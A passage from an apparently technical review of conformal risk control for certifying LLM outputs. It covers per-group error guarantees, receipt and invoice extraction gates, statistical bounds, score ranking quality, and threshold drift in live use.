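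A group with a higher error rate also needs more human review. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a formula for the minimum. If 11% of a group's claims are wrong, at least 9.2% of its claims must go to human reviewers to bring the error rate among accepted claims down to 2%, even if the score separates correct claims from wrong ones perfectly.

Rare groups may have too few labels for any useful limit. Rahman and colleagues wanted a 1% limit on the average joint rate for each role, which requires at least 99 calibration arguments with no false acceptances. They had 145 to 531 targets for each language model, but at most 22 credentials, such as passwords, in any calibration set. They therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pool had enough labels, but its certificate covers only the average rate across the pool, not the rate for each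 role. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, a 1% limit on the pool would allow an error rate of up to 20% for credentials.

### Why a guarantee can't cover every individual claim

Smaller groups give more specific guarantees, but a company can't shrink them until each claim has its own guarantee without making further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, so that no exact combination repeats, a method that guarantees 95% for each patient without further assumptions must give ranges of infinite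 average length.

The same reasoning applies to an acceptance gate. Suppose no two invoices are exactly alike. The calibration set then contains no field with exactly the same details as the next one, so the company can't rule out that such a field is always false. The gate would behave the same way whether or not it was. To keep the joint rate at or below 2% for every individual field, the gate would therefore have to accept each field with a probability of at most 2%. To do the same for the accepted-set rate, it would have to accept nothing. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for inference about the mean or median outcome of people with given characteristics.

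A weaker guarantee might cover every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Barber and colleagues show that simply lowering the overall error target from 5% to 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, achieves this. They also prove that no method can do essentially better while covering every such group. This limit is the same product as in the result for tool calls, but here it applies even to a method that sees every patient's characteristics, because there are too many possible groups to check.

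Guarantees are possible for a fixed list of groups, even if the groups overlap, as "account numbers" and "fields from phone photographs" do. Barber and colleagues handle overlaps by using the widest range that any of a patient's groups requires. Similarly, a gate would use the strictest threshold among a claim's groups. That works for the joint rate but may fail for the accepted-set rate, which can rise when a threshold becomes stricter.

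### Three ways that calibration went wrong on receipts

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tests several calibration rules on real documents and releases the software as VerifyDoc. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 read the text of 800 receipts from the public CORD collection and extracted 13,859 fields, 49% of them correctly.

The checker combines five signals, including the model's stated confidence, the agreement among three readings, whether software can find the value on the page, and how ambiguous the match is. If the extracted value is "2" and the receipt contains a "2" in eight places, finding it is weak evidence, so the checker divides the match score by eight.

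Gurram starts with a common rule that uses the loosest threshold for which (F + 1)/(A + 1) ≤ α, where A is the number of accepted calibration fields and F is the number of those that are false. At a 10% target, this rule allows only a tenth of an error more than SCOPE's rule for LLM judges, and both aim for a limit that holds on average. Gurram identifies three problems with using the common rule on documents.

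Errors cluster within receipts, which Gurram estimates cuts the effective number of calibration fields roughly in half. In a test on 6,901 fields with a 10% target, the false rate among accepted fields averaged 10.5% and exceeded the target on half of the random splits. This is weak evidence of harm from clustering, because a limit on the average rate allows many splits to exceed the target even without clustering, and the search for a threshold may explain part of the small overshoot. As with claims from one long answer, clustering does more harm to high-probability certificates than to average limits.

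Training the score and setting the threshold on the same fields causes a more serious problem. The score has partly memorised which of those fields are wrong, so errors look rarer in calibration than they are on new fields. With a flexible score built from decision trees, the gate accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of the accepted fields were false, and this error rate exceeded 10% on 95% of splits. When Gurram trained the score on half of the calibration receipts and set the threshold on the other half, the gate accepted 26.6% of fields, and 9.2% of those were false.

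Tied scores caused the third problem. During one run, the software for one signal failed silently and returned zero for every field. Without that signal, many fields had the same score, and a threshold must accept all tied fields or none. The smallest set the gate could test contained 245 fields, of which 11.4% were false, so nothing passed at a 10% target. Gurram confirmed the cause by setting the same signal to zero in an intact dataset, where the share of fields with a certificate fell from 3.0% to 0.1%.

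### What each level of guarantee accepted

On the full set of receipts, Gurram then compares procedures with progressively stronger guarantees. The target is 10%, and δ is 10% where it applies. The figures are averages over 40 splits. All procedures except the first divide the fields into three groups by how strongly the page supports the extracted value.

| Procedure | Accepted | False among accepted | Splits above 10% |
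|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit, flexible score | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Average limit, simple score | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| Exact test, assuming independent fields | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| Exact test, adjusted for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Test on whole receipts | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The drop from the first row to the second comes from the change of score, not from a stronger guarantee. The simple score is a logistic regression on the five signals, and the last three rows use it too.

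Only the last procedure makes a realistic assumption, that the receipts are independent. It limits the average false share per receipt, not the false rate among all accepted fields. On 47.5% of splits it accepted nothing, which the table counts as an error rate of zero. On the remaining splits, the average error rate was 3.8%. The procedure also trained the simple score on the same fields it used for calibration. When Gurram used separate data for the two, with about 400 receipts in total, acceptance fell from 6.0% to 0.6%, so the most defensible certificate covered almost no fields.

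The gate accepted fewer false fields than these figures suggest. One version of the first procedure had a measured error rate of 9.7%, but when three people independently checked 149 of the fields it accepted, they found only two false ones, or 1.3%. Gurram attributes the difference to the automatic labels, which wrongly marked some correct fields as false. In a wider check of CORD, 21% of the supposed errors were correct, but correcting for that proportion would only reduce 9.7% to about 7.7%, or 11 errors among 149 fields. Labelling mistakes must therefore have been much more common among accepted fields, which is plausible because a correct field tends to score highly even when it is labelled false.

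### When separate thresholds accept more

Gurram also tested whether separate thresholds let the gate accept more fields. The next table compares groupings on the same receipts, with false rates for the flexible score in brackets.

| Grouping | Simple score, average limit | Simple score, exact test | Flexible score, average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all fields | 13.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% (9.6%) |
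| Support on the page | 21.8% | 17.1% | 30.7% (10.3%) |
| Common field names | 14.4% | 4.3% | 27.2% (10.1%) |
| Broad field types | 12.7% | 9.7% | 29.5% (10.5%) |

With the simple score, grouping by support on the page clearly helped, while grouping by field name or type made little difference or reduced acceptance. With the flexible score, every grouping accepted less than a single threshold did and slightly exceeded the target. The flexible score already used the field type as an input, so separate thresholds mainly divided the labels into smaller samples.

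The benefit also depended on the documents and the language model. On FUNSD, a collection of forms where 68% of the extracted fields were correct, the exact test accepted 28.0% of fields with one threshold and 14.9% with three support groups. When two weaker models read the CORD receipts, the certificates covered at most 0.5% of fields under any grouping.

Gurram offers two theorems to explain this pattern, but the example of dates and account numbers shows that neither holds as stated. According to the first theorem, separate thresholds accept at least as many fields as a single threshold when the score can't distinguish correct fields from incorrect ones within a group. If the example's error rates are the true ones and scores have the same distribution in both groups, a single threshold can accept all 1,000 fields at a 2% target, while separate thresholds can accept only the 900 dates.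 Separate thresholds do better at a 1.5% target, because a single threshold can then accept nothing.

Contrary to the second theorem, a single threshold can give groups different error rates even when the score predicts the chance of an error equally well in every group. Suppose every date scores 0.99, every account number scores 0.89, and those scores are exactly right. A threshold of 0.85 accepts all of them, with error rates of 1% for dates and 11% for account numbers. An accurate score does mean that separate thresholds can't increase total acceptance. Thresholds that keep every group within the target also keep the overall rate within it, and accepting the highest-scoring fields is the way to accept the most fields within an overall target. A better score therefore removes one reason for separate thresholds, but the company may still need them to limit errors in a particular kind of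 field.

### Approving fields from financial documents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, describe a gate from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, reads each page and extracts the fields. The checker then computes 34 features of three kinds:

- Perception features measure whether the print is legible and whether separate text-recognition software read the same characters.
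- Layout features measure whether the value is where that field usually appears in similar past documents.
- Validation features check formats and sums, such as whether the net amount plus tax equals the total, and whether a second model extracted the same value.

A set of decision trees combines these features into one score. If two models disagree about a value, the system keeps the value with the higher score. On one broadcasting document, Gemini gave the issue date as 08/06/2020 with a stated confidence of 99.5%, but this was the print date in the footer. The checker gave it a score of 0.083, because issue dates rarely appear in the footer, and gave Qwen's correct date 0.943.

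The table shows how many fields the gate approved automatically when it could use both models.

| Documents | Field types | 5% error target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE, real invoices | 19 | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| FATURA, synthetic invoices | 14 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| VRDU, advertising orders | 9 | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

Jin and colleagues report that the error rate among approved fields stayed at or below each target. A gate with a 10% error target approved between 0.1% and 7.0% of fields when it used only a model's stated confidence as the score. The new score ranks fields much better.

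The certificate is harder to assess because Jin and colleagues don't report δ, the number of calibration fields, or the error rate for any field type. They say they apply Learn then Test separately to each type. Their largest training sets contain about 2,600 fields, roughly half of the DocILE data. If they used the entire other half for calibration, each of the 19 types would have about 135 labelled fields on average. At the 28.1% approval rate for the 5% target, about 38 of those would be approved. With δ = 10%, the exact binomial test needs at least 45 approved fields to certify a 5% error rate, even if none is wrong. A typical field type would therefore fail, so it is unlikely that every type has its own 5% certificate at that approval rate.

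The labels are also lenient for dates. The matching rule ignores the order of day, month and year, and accepts two dates that share at least two of these components. As described, it would count 7 June 2020 as a correct reading of 12 June 2020. A certificate based on these labels would be weak evidence that a payment deadline is right.

### A gate that issued no certificate

*VERA-8B* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applies a similar gate to whole documents. Its language model checks companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for signs of audit risk, such as weak internal controls. The model either reports a risk and quotes the supporting text, or reports none. Uncertain cases go to a person.

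The system automatically decided 258 of 310 test filings (83.2%), and 5 of those decisions were wrong, an error rate of 1.94%. Liu and Chen had decided in advance to issue a certificate only if a finite-sample bound on false acceptances passed. The bound failed, so they published the results without a certificate.

The overall rate also averages over two groups with very different error rates. The system was correct in all 182 automatic decisions where it reported no risk. All five errors were among the 76 filings where it reported a risk, an error rate of 6.6%. The system's evidence check had approved the quotations in all 76, so it didn't catch these errors.

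If the test filings were independent, the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate at δ = 5% would be about 4% for all automatic decisions and 13% for the reported risks. Liu and Chen had only 99 filings for calibration. If the system had automatically reported a risk in about a quarter of them, as it did in the test, the bound for reported risks would have been about 12% even if none of those reports had been wrong.

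## Score quality and the share of claims that can be accepted

The audit-risk gate failed certification partly because it had few labels. A gate can also fail because its score doesn't separate true claims from false ones, and more labels can't fix that. Kotte tested how often certification succeeds for six freely downloadable language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. With error targets between 5% and 20%, the most successful of three statistical bounds certified a threshold in only 80 of 716 attempts.

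### What the 716 attempts were

Kotte tested the models on eight datasets. Three involved extracting names from text, two contained factual questions, two contained multiple-choice exam questions, and one involved filling in the fields of a JSON record. Kotte gave the outputs up to six scores, which produced 179 combinations of model, dataset and score, and tried each combination with targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. For each attempt, Kotte used 60% of the dataset for calibration, tested thresholds in a fixed order from strict to loose, and set δ at 10%.

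An answer to a question is either right or wrong, but the loss for names and JSON records is a fraction that rises as the model misses correct entries or adds wrong ones. For names and records, the gate therefore limits the average loss among accepted outputs rather than the share of false claims.

| Task | Average loss without a gate | Attempts | Certified, Hoeffding | Certified, Bernstein | Certified, betting |
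|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting names | 46% | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Factual questions | 62% | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple choice | 42% | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| JSON records | 3% | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| All | | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

The average losses exclude the largest model. Nearly all the certificates are for JSON records, where the average loss was already below every target, so a gate could often accept everything regardless of which score it used. These tasks also came from templates, which may make them unusually easy. On the other three tasks, at most 8 of 628 attempts succeeded.

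The same imbalance affects Kotte's comparison with simple thresholds without a guarantee. With a 10% target, those thresholds sent about 85% of outputs to people, while the certified gates sent 7.5%. But the 7.5% figure leaves out every failed attempt, so it mostly describes JSON records.

Kotte explains the failures mainly by a lower limit on how many outputs must go to people. The limit is correct but too low to explain most of the failures.

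### The least that people must review

Let μ be the base false rate and A the acceptance rate. If the accepted-set false rate is at most α, the accepted false claims make up at most αA of all claims. The remaining false claims, at least μ − αA, go to people. People receive a share 1 − A in total, so μ − αA can't exceed 1 − A. Rearranging gives:

- share sent to people ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

In the running example, 8% of claims are false and the target is 2%, so people must review at least 6.1% of claims. Of 1,000 claims, an ideal gate would accept all 920 true ones and could also accept 18 of the 80 false ones without exceeding the target. A gate reaches the minimum only if every claim it sends to people is false.

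For Kotte's largest model, the average loss was 24% when it extracted names from news articles. With a 10% target, the formula gives a minimum review share of 15.6%. The formula still gives a lower bound when losses are fractional, because no loss exceeds 1, but the true minimum may be higher. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is 25%. The formula gives a minimum review share of one third, but even with a perfect ranking, people would have to review half the outputs, because the best half has an average loss of 25%.

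Rejecting the minimum 15.6% of outputs would still let the gate accept 84%. Yet no name-extraction run obtained a certificate at a 10% target, with any model, score or bound. Kotte had only two scores for the largest model, both based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Across the models, these scores ranked outputs on the news dataset little better than chance. The largest model did obtain a certificate on this dataset at a 25% target, but its average loss was 24%, so the gate could meet that target without a score.

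### How much the score must separate true from false

A second calculation shows what a real score has to achieve. Suppose a threshold accepts a share a of the true claims and a share b of the false ones. The accepted false claims are μb of all claims, and the accepted true claims are (1 − μ)a. The accepted-set false rate is at most α when μb(1 − α) ≤ α(1 − μ)a, which means:

- a/b ≥ μ(1 − α)/(α(1 − μ))

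If 8% of claims are false, a gate must accept true claims at 4.3 times the rate of false ones to keep the false share of accepted claims to 2%, and at 17.3 times the rate to keep it to 0.5%. Out of 1,000 claims, a gate that accepted all 920 true ones could accept only 4 of the 80 false ones and still meet the 0.5% target.

The strict threshold in the running example accepts 588 of the 920 true claims, or 63.9%, and 12 of the 80 false ones, or 15%. The ratio of these two rates is 4.3, which just meets the 2% target on the observed counts and leaves no margin for sampling error. The strict threshold also sends 40% of claims to people, compared with the minimum of 6.1%, and nearly all of the extra review is due to imperfect ranking. The loose threshold has a ratio of 3.6 and misses the target.

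An uninformative score accepts true and false claims at the same rate, so the ratio of the two rates is 1 at every threshold. The required ratio is above 1 whenever μ exceeds α, so no threshold can meet the target and people must review every claim. A limit on the joint rate can hide this problem, as it did for the random checker of proof steps.

A more accurate model can meet the same target with a weaker score. On the TriviaQA questions, Kotte's smallest model was wrong 55% of the time, so a 10% target required a ratio of 11. The largest was wrong 27% of the time and needed a ratio of 3.3.

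### Why the top of the ranking matters most

Researchers usually summarise a score by its AUROC, the chance that a random true claim scores above a random false one. Random scores have an AUROC of 50%, and perfect ones 100%. The AUROC counts every such pair equally, including pairs in which a strict gate would send both claims to people.

Suppose two checkers score the 1,000 claims in the running example. Checker A ranks 48 of the 80 false claims below every true claim, but its scores for the other 32 are indistinguishable from its scores for true claims. Checker B ranks 552 of the 920 true claims above all other claims and mixes the remaining 368 at random with the 80 false claims.

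| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 80% | 80% |
| Acceptance rate at a 2% target | 0% | 62% |
| Acceptance rate at a 3.5% target | 95% | 69% |

With Checker A, about 3.4% of the accepted claims are false at any threshold strict enough to reject the 48 false claims that are easy to recognise, so it is useless for a 2% target but excellent for a 3.5% one. The AUROC doesn't show which checker a company should buy, because that depends on the company's target.

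A high AUROC can also be insufficient when most claims are false. Kotte's best general-purpose score was self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that match the model's main answer. Its average AUROC was about 80% on Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into Google. But the models answered 80% of these questions wrongly, so meeting even a 20% error target required accepting correct answers at 16 times the rate of wrong ones, and no answers passed.

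*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) found a similar contrast in 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict from the facts whether the court had found a violation. A probability from Claude Opus 4.8 and a score based on word frequencies both had an AUROC of 83%. When 95% of automatic predictions had to be right, almost no cases could be decided automatically using Claude's probability, compared with 42% using the word-frequency score.

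This is weaker evidence than the made-up example, because the AUROC here measures how well a score separates violations from non-violations, not right predictions from wrong ones. Saka also adjusted the scores using the same 200 cases, which can make the acceptance rate look too high. The 42% accepted is 84 cases, with at most four errors. Even if Saka had fixed the threshold in advance, four errors would give an exact upper bound of about 11% on the error rate at δ = 5%.

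Accurate probabilities don't guarantee a useful ranking. A checker that gives every claim in the running example a 92% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated but ranks no claim above another. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves the accepted set unchanged at any given acceptance rate. Coarse rescaling can make the ranking worse by giving many claims the same score.

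Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, made the stated confidence much more accurate but hardly improved the trade-off between acceptance and error. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the trade-off most, because it changed the order of the images. They also suggest training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the existing score does, the score is missing useful information.

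### Confident errors

Checker A's 32 convincing false claims resemble errors found in real language models. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied semantic entropy, a score of how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The entropy is zero if a model gives the same answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. For a small Qwen model on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers were tied at zero, so no threshold could separate them.

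Filtering a Ministral model's answers to biomedical questions with scores of this kind couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% while accepting a useful share of the answers. When Phillips and colleagues tuned the threshold for a stricter target, the actual error rate stayed well above it, whereas a certified gate would have accepted nothing. Their rule had no safety margin, and when a gate accepted no answers, they recorded the error rate for all answers instead, which may explain part of the overshoot.

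More labels don't reduce errors of this kind, so they bring the upper bound for Checker A closer to 3.4% but never down to 2%. Kotte's results fit this pattern, although they don't isolate the cause. When Kotte raised the share of data used for calibration from 10% to 40%, the betting bound's success rate rose from 4.2% to 10.5%. Raising the share to 70% brought the success rate only to 11.9%.

A score that uses different information can help. Phillips and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer would be right, then combined this prediction with the entropy. The classifier gave different scores to many answers that were tied at zero entropy. Averaged over four models, the combined score usually ranked answers better and brought error rates closer to their targets. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on a set of hard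 medical questions that the models often got wrong. There, adding the classifier did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets.

### Three bounds, and why their order can change

The choice of bound determines how much labelled evidence a gate needs once its score is good enough. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds both start with R̂, the average loss among the n calibration claims that a threshold accepts, and add a margin for bad luck. Kotte's versions use L = ln(2/δ):

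- Hoeffding: R̂ + √(L/2n)
- Bernstein: R̂ + √(2VL/n) + 7L/(3(n − 1))

V is the observed variance of the losses. When each claim is either right or wrong, V equals R̂(1 − R̂), which is small when errors are rare and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when half the claims are false. Hoeffding's margin always allows for that maximum. Bernstein's first margin matches Hoeffding's when V is 1/4 and shrinks as V falls. Bernstein's second margin covers the uncertainty in estimating V.

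The betting bound is based on a hypothetical gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the loss of each labelled claim. A claim with loss r multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + κ(α − r), where κ is a stake between 0 and 0.5 that the gambler chooses before seeing the label. If the true error rate is α or higher, the gambler can't expect to gain from any bet, so the average final wealth is at most 1. Since wealth can't be negative, it reaches 1/δ in at most a fraction δ of samples. The test therefore certifies the threshold if the final wealth is at least 1/δ, which is 10 when δ is 10%.

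For the strict threshold with a 4% target and a constant stake of 0.5, each true claim multiplies the wealth by 1.02 and each false one by 0.52. After 588 true claims and 12 false ones, the wealth is about 45 and the threshold passes. With a 3% target, the wealth would be about 2 and the threshold would fail. The next table gives the lowest target that each bound could certify with these 600 claims at δ = 10%.

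| Bound | Lowest target it can certify |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 7.0% |
| Bernstein | 4.6% |
| Betting, constant stake of 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Exact binomial | 3.0% |

Kotte varies the stake based on earlier results and uses the lowest final wealth across 22 orderings of the claims, so the actual test can differ slightly from this calculation.

At Kotte's four strict targets, Bernstein certified everything that Hoeffding did, and betting certified everything that Bernstein did. At looser targets, Hoeffding certified more than Bernstein. With a 30% target, Hoeffding certified 42 of the 179 combinations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. With a 40% target, Hoeffding certified 57, betting 55 and Bernstein 48.

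The order changes because a looser target allows thresholds that accept more errors, which brings the variance closer to its maximum. Bernstein's first margin is then hardly smaller than Hoeffding's, but Bernstein still adds a second margin. In one TriviaQA example, the threshold accepted 222 calibration answers, 21.6% of them wrong. Hoeffding's margin was 8.2 percentage points, giving a bound of 29.8%, which met a 30% target. Bernstein's two margins were 6.8 and 3.2 points, giving a bound of 31.6%, which exceeded the target.

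Bernstein improves relative to Hoeffding as the sample grows, because its second margin shrinks faster than its first. At δ = 10%, Bernstein is tighter than Hoeffding for right-or-wrong claims when the observed error rate is below about 6% with 120 accepted claims, or below about 18% with 600. Hoeffding is always tighter with fewer than 35 accepted claims.

Adapting to the variance also helps gates that accept few claims. Under the bounds compared in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, lowering the minimum acceptance rate from 100% to 25% makes a Hoeffding-based margin four times as large, but only doubles the main part of a Bernstein-based one.

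For claims that are either right or wrong, the exact binomial test largely removes the need to choose among Kotte's three bounds. In the TriviaQA example, it gives an upper bound of about 26%, below the 30% target. For fractional losses, Kotte also tried the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which combines two tighter tail estimates. This bound certified 94 of the 716 attempts, including every attempt the other three had certified.

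Kotte nevertheless kept the other bounds as the main results because no gate certified with them exceeded its target on the test data in the main run. The Hoeffding–Bentkus gates exceeded their targets in 6 of 479 certifications over five runs, or about 1.3%. That rate is well below the δ of 10%, so it is not a good reason to prefer the looser bounds.

The choice of bound had little effect on the share of claims that went to human review. In the 51 attempts that all three main bounds certified, that share averaged 7.6% with Hoeffding, 6.9% with Bernstein and 6.2% with betting. Outside JSON records, switching from the loosest of these bounds to the tightest added only four certificates.

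### Combining several scores

Different scores can catch different errors, so combining them could improve a gate, but Kotte found an average AUROC gain of only 0.4 percentage points. Kotte used half of the calibration data to train a logistic regression that combined the available scores, and the other half to set thresholds. The combined score improved the AUROC in 23 of 34 combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, the AUROC fell by 15 points because the regression had too little data.

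The combined score certified nothing that an individual score couldn't. With the betting bound, it succeeded in 2 of 136 attempts, while at least one individual score succeeded in 13. With the other two bounds, it never succeeded. An earlier analysis, which trained and tested the combination on the same data, had suggested an AUROC gain about seven times as large.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the combined score. Kotte counted a success if any of several individual scores passed, without correcting for their extra chances to pass. Both the combined and individual scores also had only half of the usual calibration data. The experiment therefore shows that this simple combination didn't help, but it doesn't rule out that other ways of combining scores could.

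Saka, who works for the legal-AI company JudicialMind, tried more elaborate combinations on the court cases. A language model scored each paragraph, and several formulas combined the scores into a prediction for the whole case. GPT-5.5's direct estimate had an AUROC of 85%, but its combined paragraph scores reached only 78%. One of the formulas, Dempster–Shafer combination, counted more than twenty related paragraphs as separate strong evidence and so produced a prediction with almost complete certainty. In a test with word-frequency scores, it gave few definite predictions, and about three quarters of them were wrong.

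Saka then dropped that formula, recalibrated the scores and set thresholds with the exact binomial bound. On 1,000 cases with a 95% accuracy requirement, the gate accepted 14%, and 96.8% of its automatic predictions were right. The court had found a violation in 89.8% of these cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would be wrong 10.2% of the time. With a score that identified that program's errors perfectly, only 5.5% of cases would need to go to people to meet the same requirement, compared with the gate's 86%. The gate had a harder task because Saka set separate error limits for the two kinds of prediction, but it still exceeded the limit for predictions of no violation, the rarer kind, in 46% of random splits.

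### Scores that did raise acceptance

A higher acceptance rate can come from a weaker guarantee rather than a better score. *LEC* (2025), for example, accepts more claims by limiting only the average error instead of giving a high-probability bound.

The clearest example of a better score comes from Badshah and colleagues, whose judge reads each pair of answers in both orders. The next table compares it with their uncorrected single-reading rule on MT-Bench, a set of human judgements about chatbot answers, with a 10% error target. Each cell gives the single-reading result first and the double-reading result second.

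| Judge | AUROC | Acceptance rate | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66%, 69% | 10%, 25% | 11.6%, 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70%, 78% | 57%, 50% | 12.4%, 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71%, 73% | 43%, 50% | 10.3%, 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74%, 74% | 40%, 54% | 10.2%, 9.8% |

For Llama, the AUROC rose by only 0.3 percentage points, but the gate accepted 54% of verdicts instead of 40%. The second reading also raised the share of verdicts that matched human preferences from 75.5% to 76.7%. That lowers the required ratio only from 2.9 to 2.7, so most of the gain in acceptance probably came from better ranking among the verdicts that the gate could accept. The 14-billion-parameter judge had the largest rise in AUROC, but its acceptance rate fell. With a single reading, it had reached a higher acceptance rate only by exceeding the target error rate, at 12.4%.

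The benefit also depends on how the method uses the second reading. A simpler method reads each pair in both orders but records only whether the two verdicts agree. It makes the same final choices as the averaging method, but for the 14-billion-parameter judge its AUROC was 68%, against 78% for averaging the probabilities. Confidence that the judges stated in words was useless for ranking, with an AUROC between 45% and 50% for every judge on all three benchmarks.

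## Live streams, drift and audits of accepted claims

Even when a score ranks claims well, the system can accept too many false ones if the incoming claims change after calibration. The simplest change is a rise in the base false rate. Suppose the company in the running example switches to cheaper extraction software that makes the same kinds of mistakes more often. The strict threshold still accepts 63.9% of true claims and 15% of false ones, but more of the incoming claims are false, so a larger share of the accepted claims is false too.

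| Base false rate | Accepted per 1,000 | False among them | Joint false-accept rate | Accepted-set false rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 600 | 12 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 16% | 561 | 24 | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 492 | 45 | 4.5% | 9.1% |

At calibration, the company could certify a false rate of about 3.2% among accepted claims. That certificate is wrong once the base false rate reaches 16%, but the company may not notice because the acceptance rate has only fallen from 60% to 56%.

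If the company knows the new base rate and knows that nothing else has changed, it can recalculate the error rates from its old calibration data, as in the table. But the scores of false claims may change too. If the base rate stays at 8% and a new kind of mistake raises the share of false claims that pass from 15% to 30%, the accepted-set rate rises to 3.9%, almost as high as if the base rate had doubled.

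### Thresholds moved to new datasets

Kotte, whose study of 716 certification attempts showed that hard tasks rarely pass, also tested thresholds on new datasets. Kotte applied thresholds set on news articles to social-media posts and Wikipedia text, and thresholds set on trivia questions to questions typed into Google. The average loss among accepted outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. In the other two, the gate accepted almost nothing.

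These results are weaker evidence about drift than they look. All 16 transfers involve extracting names or answering questions, and Kotte reports that almost no runs on such tasks were certified at a 10% target, even without a change of dataset. Most of these thresholds therefore probably had no valid certificate even before the transfer. The new datasets were also very hard for the models, with average losses between 40% and 84% before any filtering. Even an ideal gate would have had to send at least a third of the outputs to people, and in the worst case 82%.

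Kotte then tried adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold after every labelled output. It also missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, at all seven step sizes. The paper gives this update:

- new threshold = old threshold + γ(α − loss)

The step size γ is 0.01, and the loss is zero when an output goes to a person. The gate accepts outputs that score at or above the threshold. The threshold falls by 0.009 if the gate accepts a completely wrong output, and rises by 0.001 if the output is right or goes to a person. The rule therefore works backwards, because it loosens the gate after mistakes and tightens it otherwise. The formula, the pseudocode and the written explanation all move the threshold in these directions.

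The results also look as if the update rule had the wrong sign. In eight transfers the gate accepted at least 90% of outputs, and in five it accepted 25% or less. With the smallest model on social-media posts, it accepted 99% of outputs, and their average loss was 53%, the same as with no gate. A rule with the correct sign would have kept the total loss from accepted outputs near 10% of all outputs, so at an average loss of 53% it could have accepted only about a fifth of them. These failures are therefore weak evidence about adaptive thresholds in general. The same doubt applies to Kotte's more favourable test on gradual changes, where the update cut violations from 15 in 25 to 1 in 25.

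Reversing the sign gives a sensible rule:

- new threshold = old threshold + γ(loss − α)

An accepted error raises the threshold by 0.009, and every other claim lowers it by 0.001. These movements balance when one incoming claim in ten is an accepted error, so the rule controls the joint rate of acceptance and error. If the gate accepts only 20% of claims, half of the accepted claims could be false. The control holds only over the long run, and the threshold rises only after an error has been accepted.

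### Fewer deaths, and patients released without review

A fall in the base false rate can also cause problems if it leads an organisation to review less. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict whether a lung-cancer patient will die within two years. The models were developed on one group of patients and tested on another with a lower death rate (28 of 123, or 22.8%). The claim is that the patient will survive two years, and accepting it means releasing the patient without human review.

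The study used 31 of the new patients to adjust the predicted probabilities to the lower death rate, another 31 to set the conformal threshold, and the remaining 61 to measure the results. It repeated this on 200 random splits with a 10% target. For the model based on clinical data, the gate sent every patient to review when it used the unadjusted scores. After the adjustment, it sent only 42.5% to review, but it skipped review for 39% of the patients who died. Conformal coverage, the figure a standard report would give, fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%.

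The released patients who died made up about 8.9% of all patients (39% of 22.8%), which is within the 10% limit on the joint rate, so no guarantee failed. But about 15% of the released patients died, compared with 22.8% of all patients, so the gate did little to pick out the safe cases. With or without the adjustment, a second model based on features of the scans released about 41% of the patients who died.

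Calibrating separately on the patients who died reduced the release rate among them to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of all patients to review. Li and colleagues attribute the high review rate to a lack of deaths in the calibration set, which is only part of the explanation. With a 10% target, separate calibration needs at least nine deaths, and a random calibration set of 31 patients contained fewer than nine in 77% of splits. When they enlarged the set to 61 patients, only 1% of splits had too few deaths, but 85% of patients still went to review, so the scores evidently don't separate the patients who died from the survivors well enough.

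### Evidence that a company may inspect at any time

A company that monitors a live gate will want to check the evidence every day, but ordinary tests aren't valid when repeated this way. If the company reruns a 5% test after each new label and stops at the first pass, a bad gate has many chances to pass by luck.

The betting test that Kotte used to certify thresholds solves this problem. If the true error rate is at or above the target, then by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, even in an endless stream. The company can therefore check the wealth after every claim and issue a certificate as soon as it reaches 1/δ.

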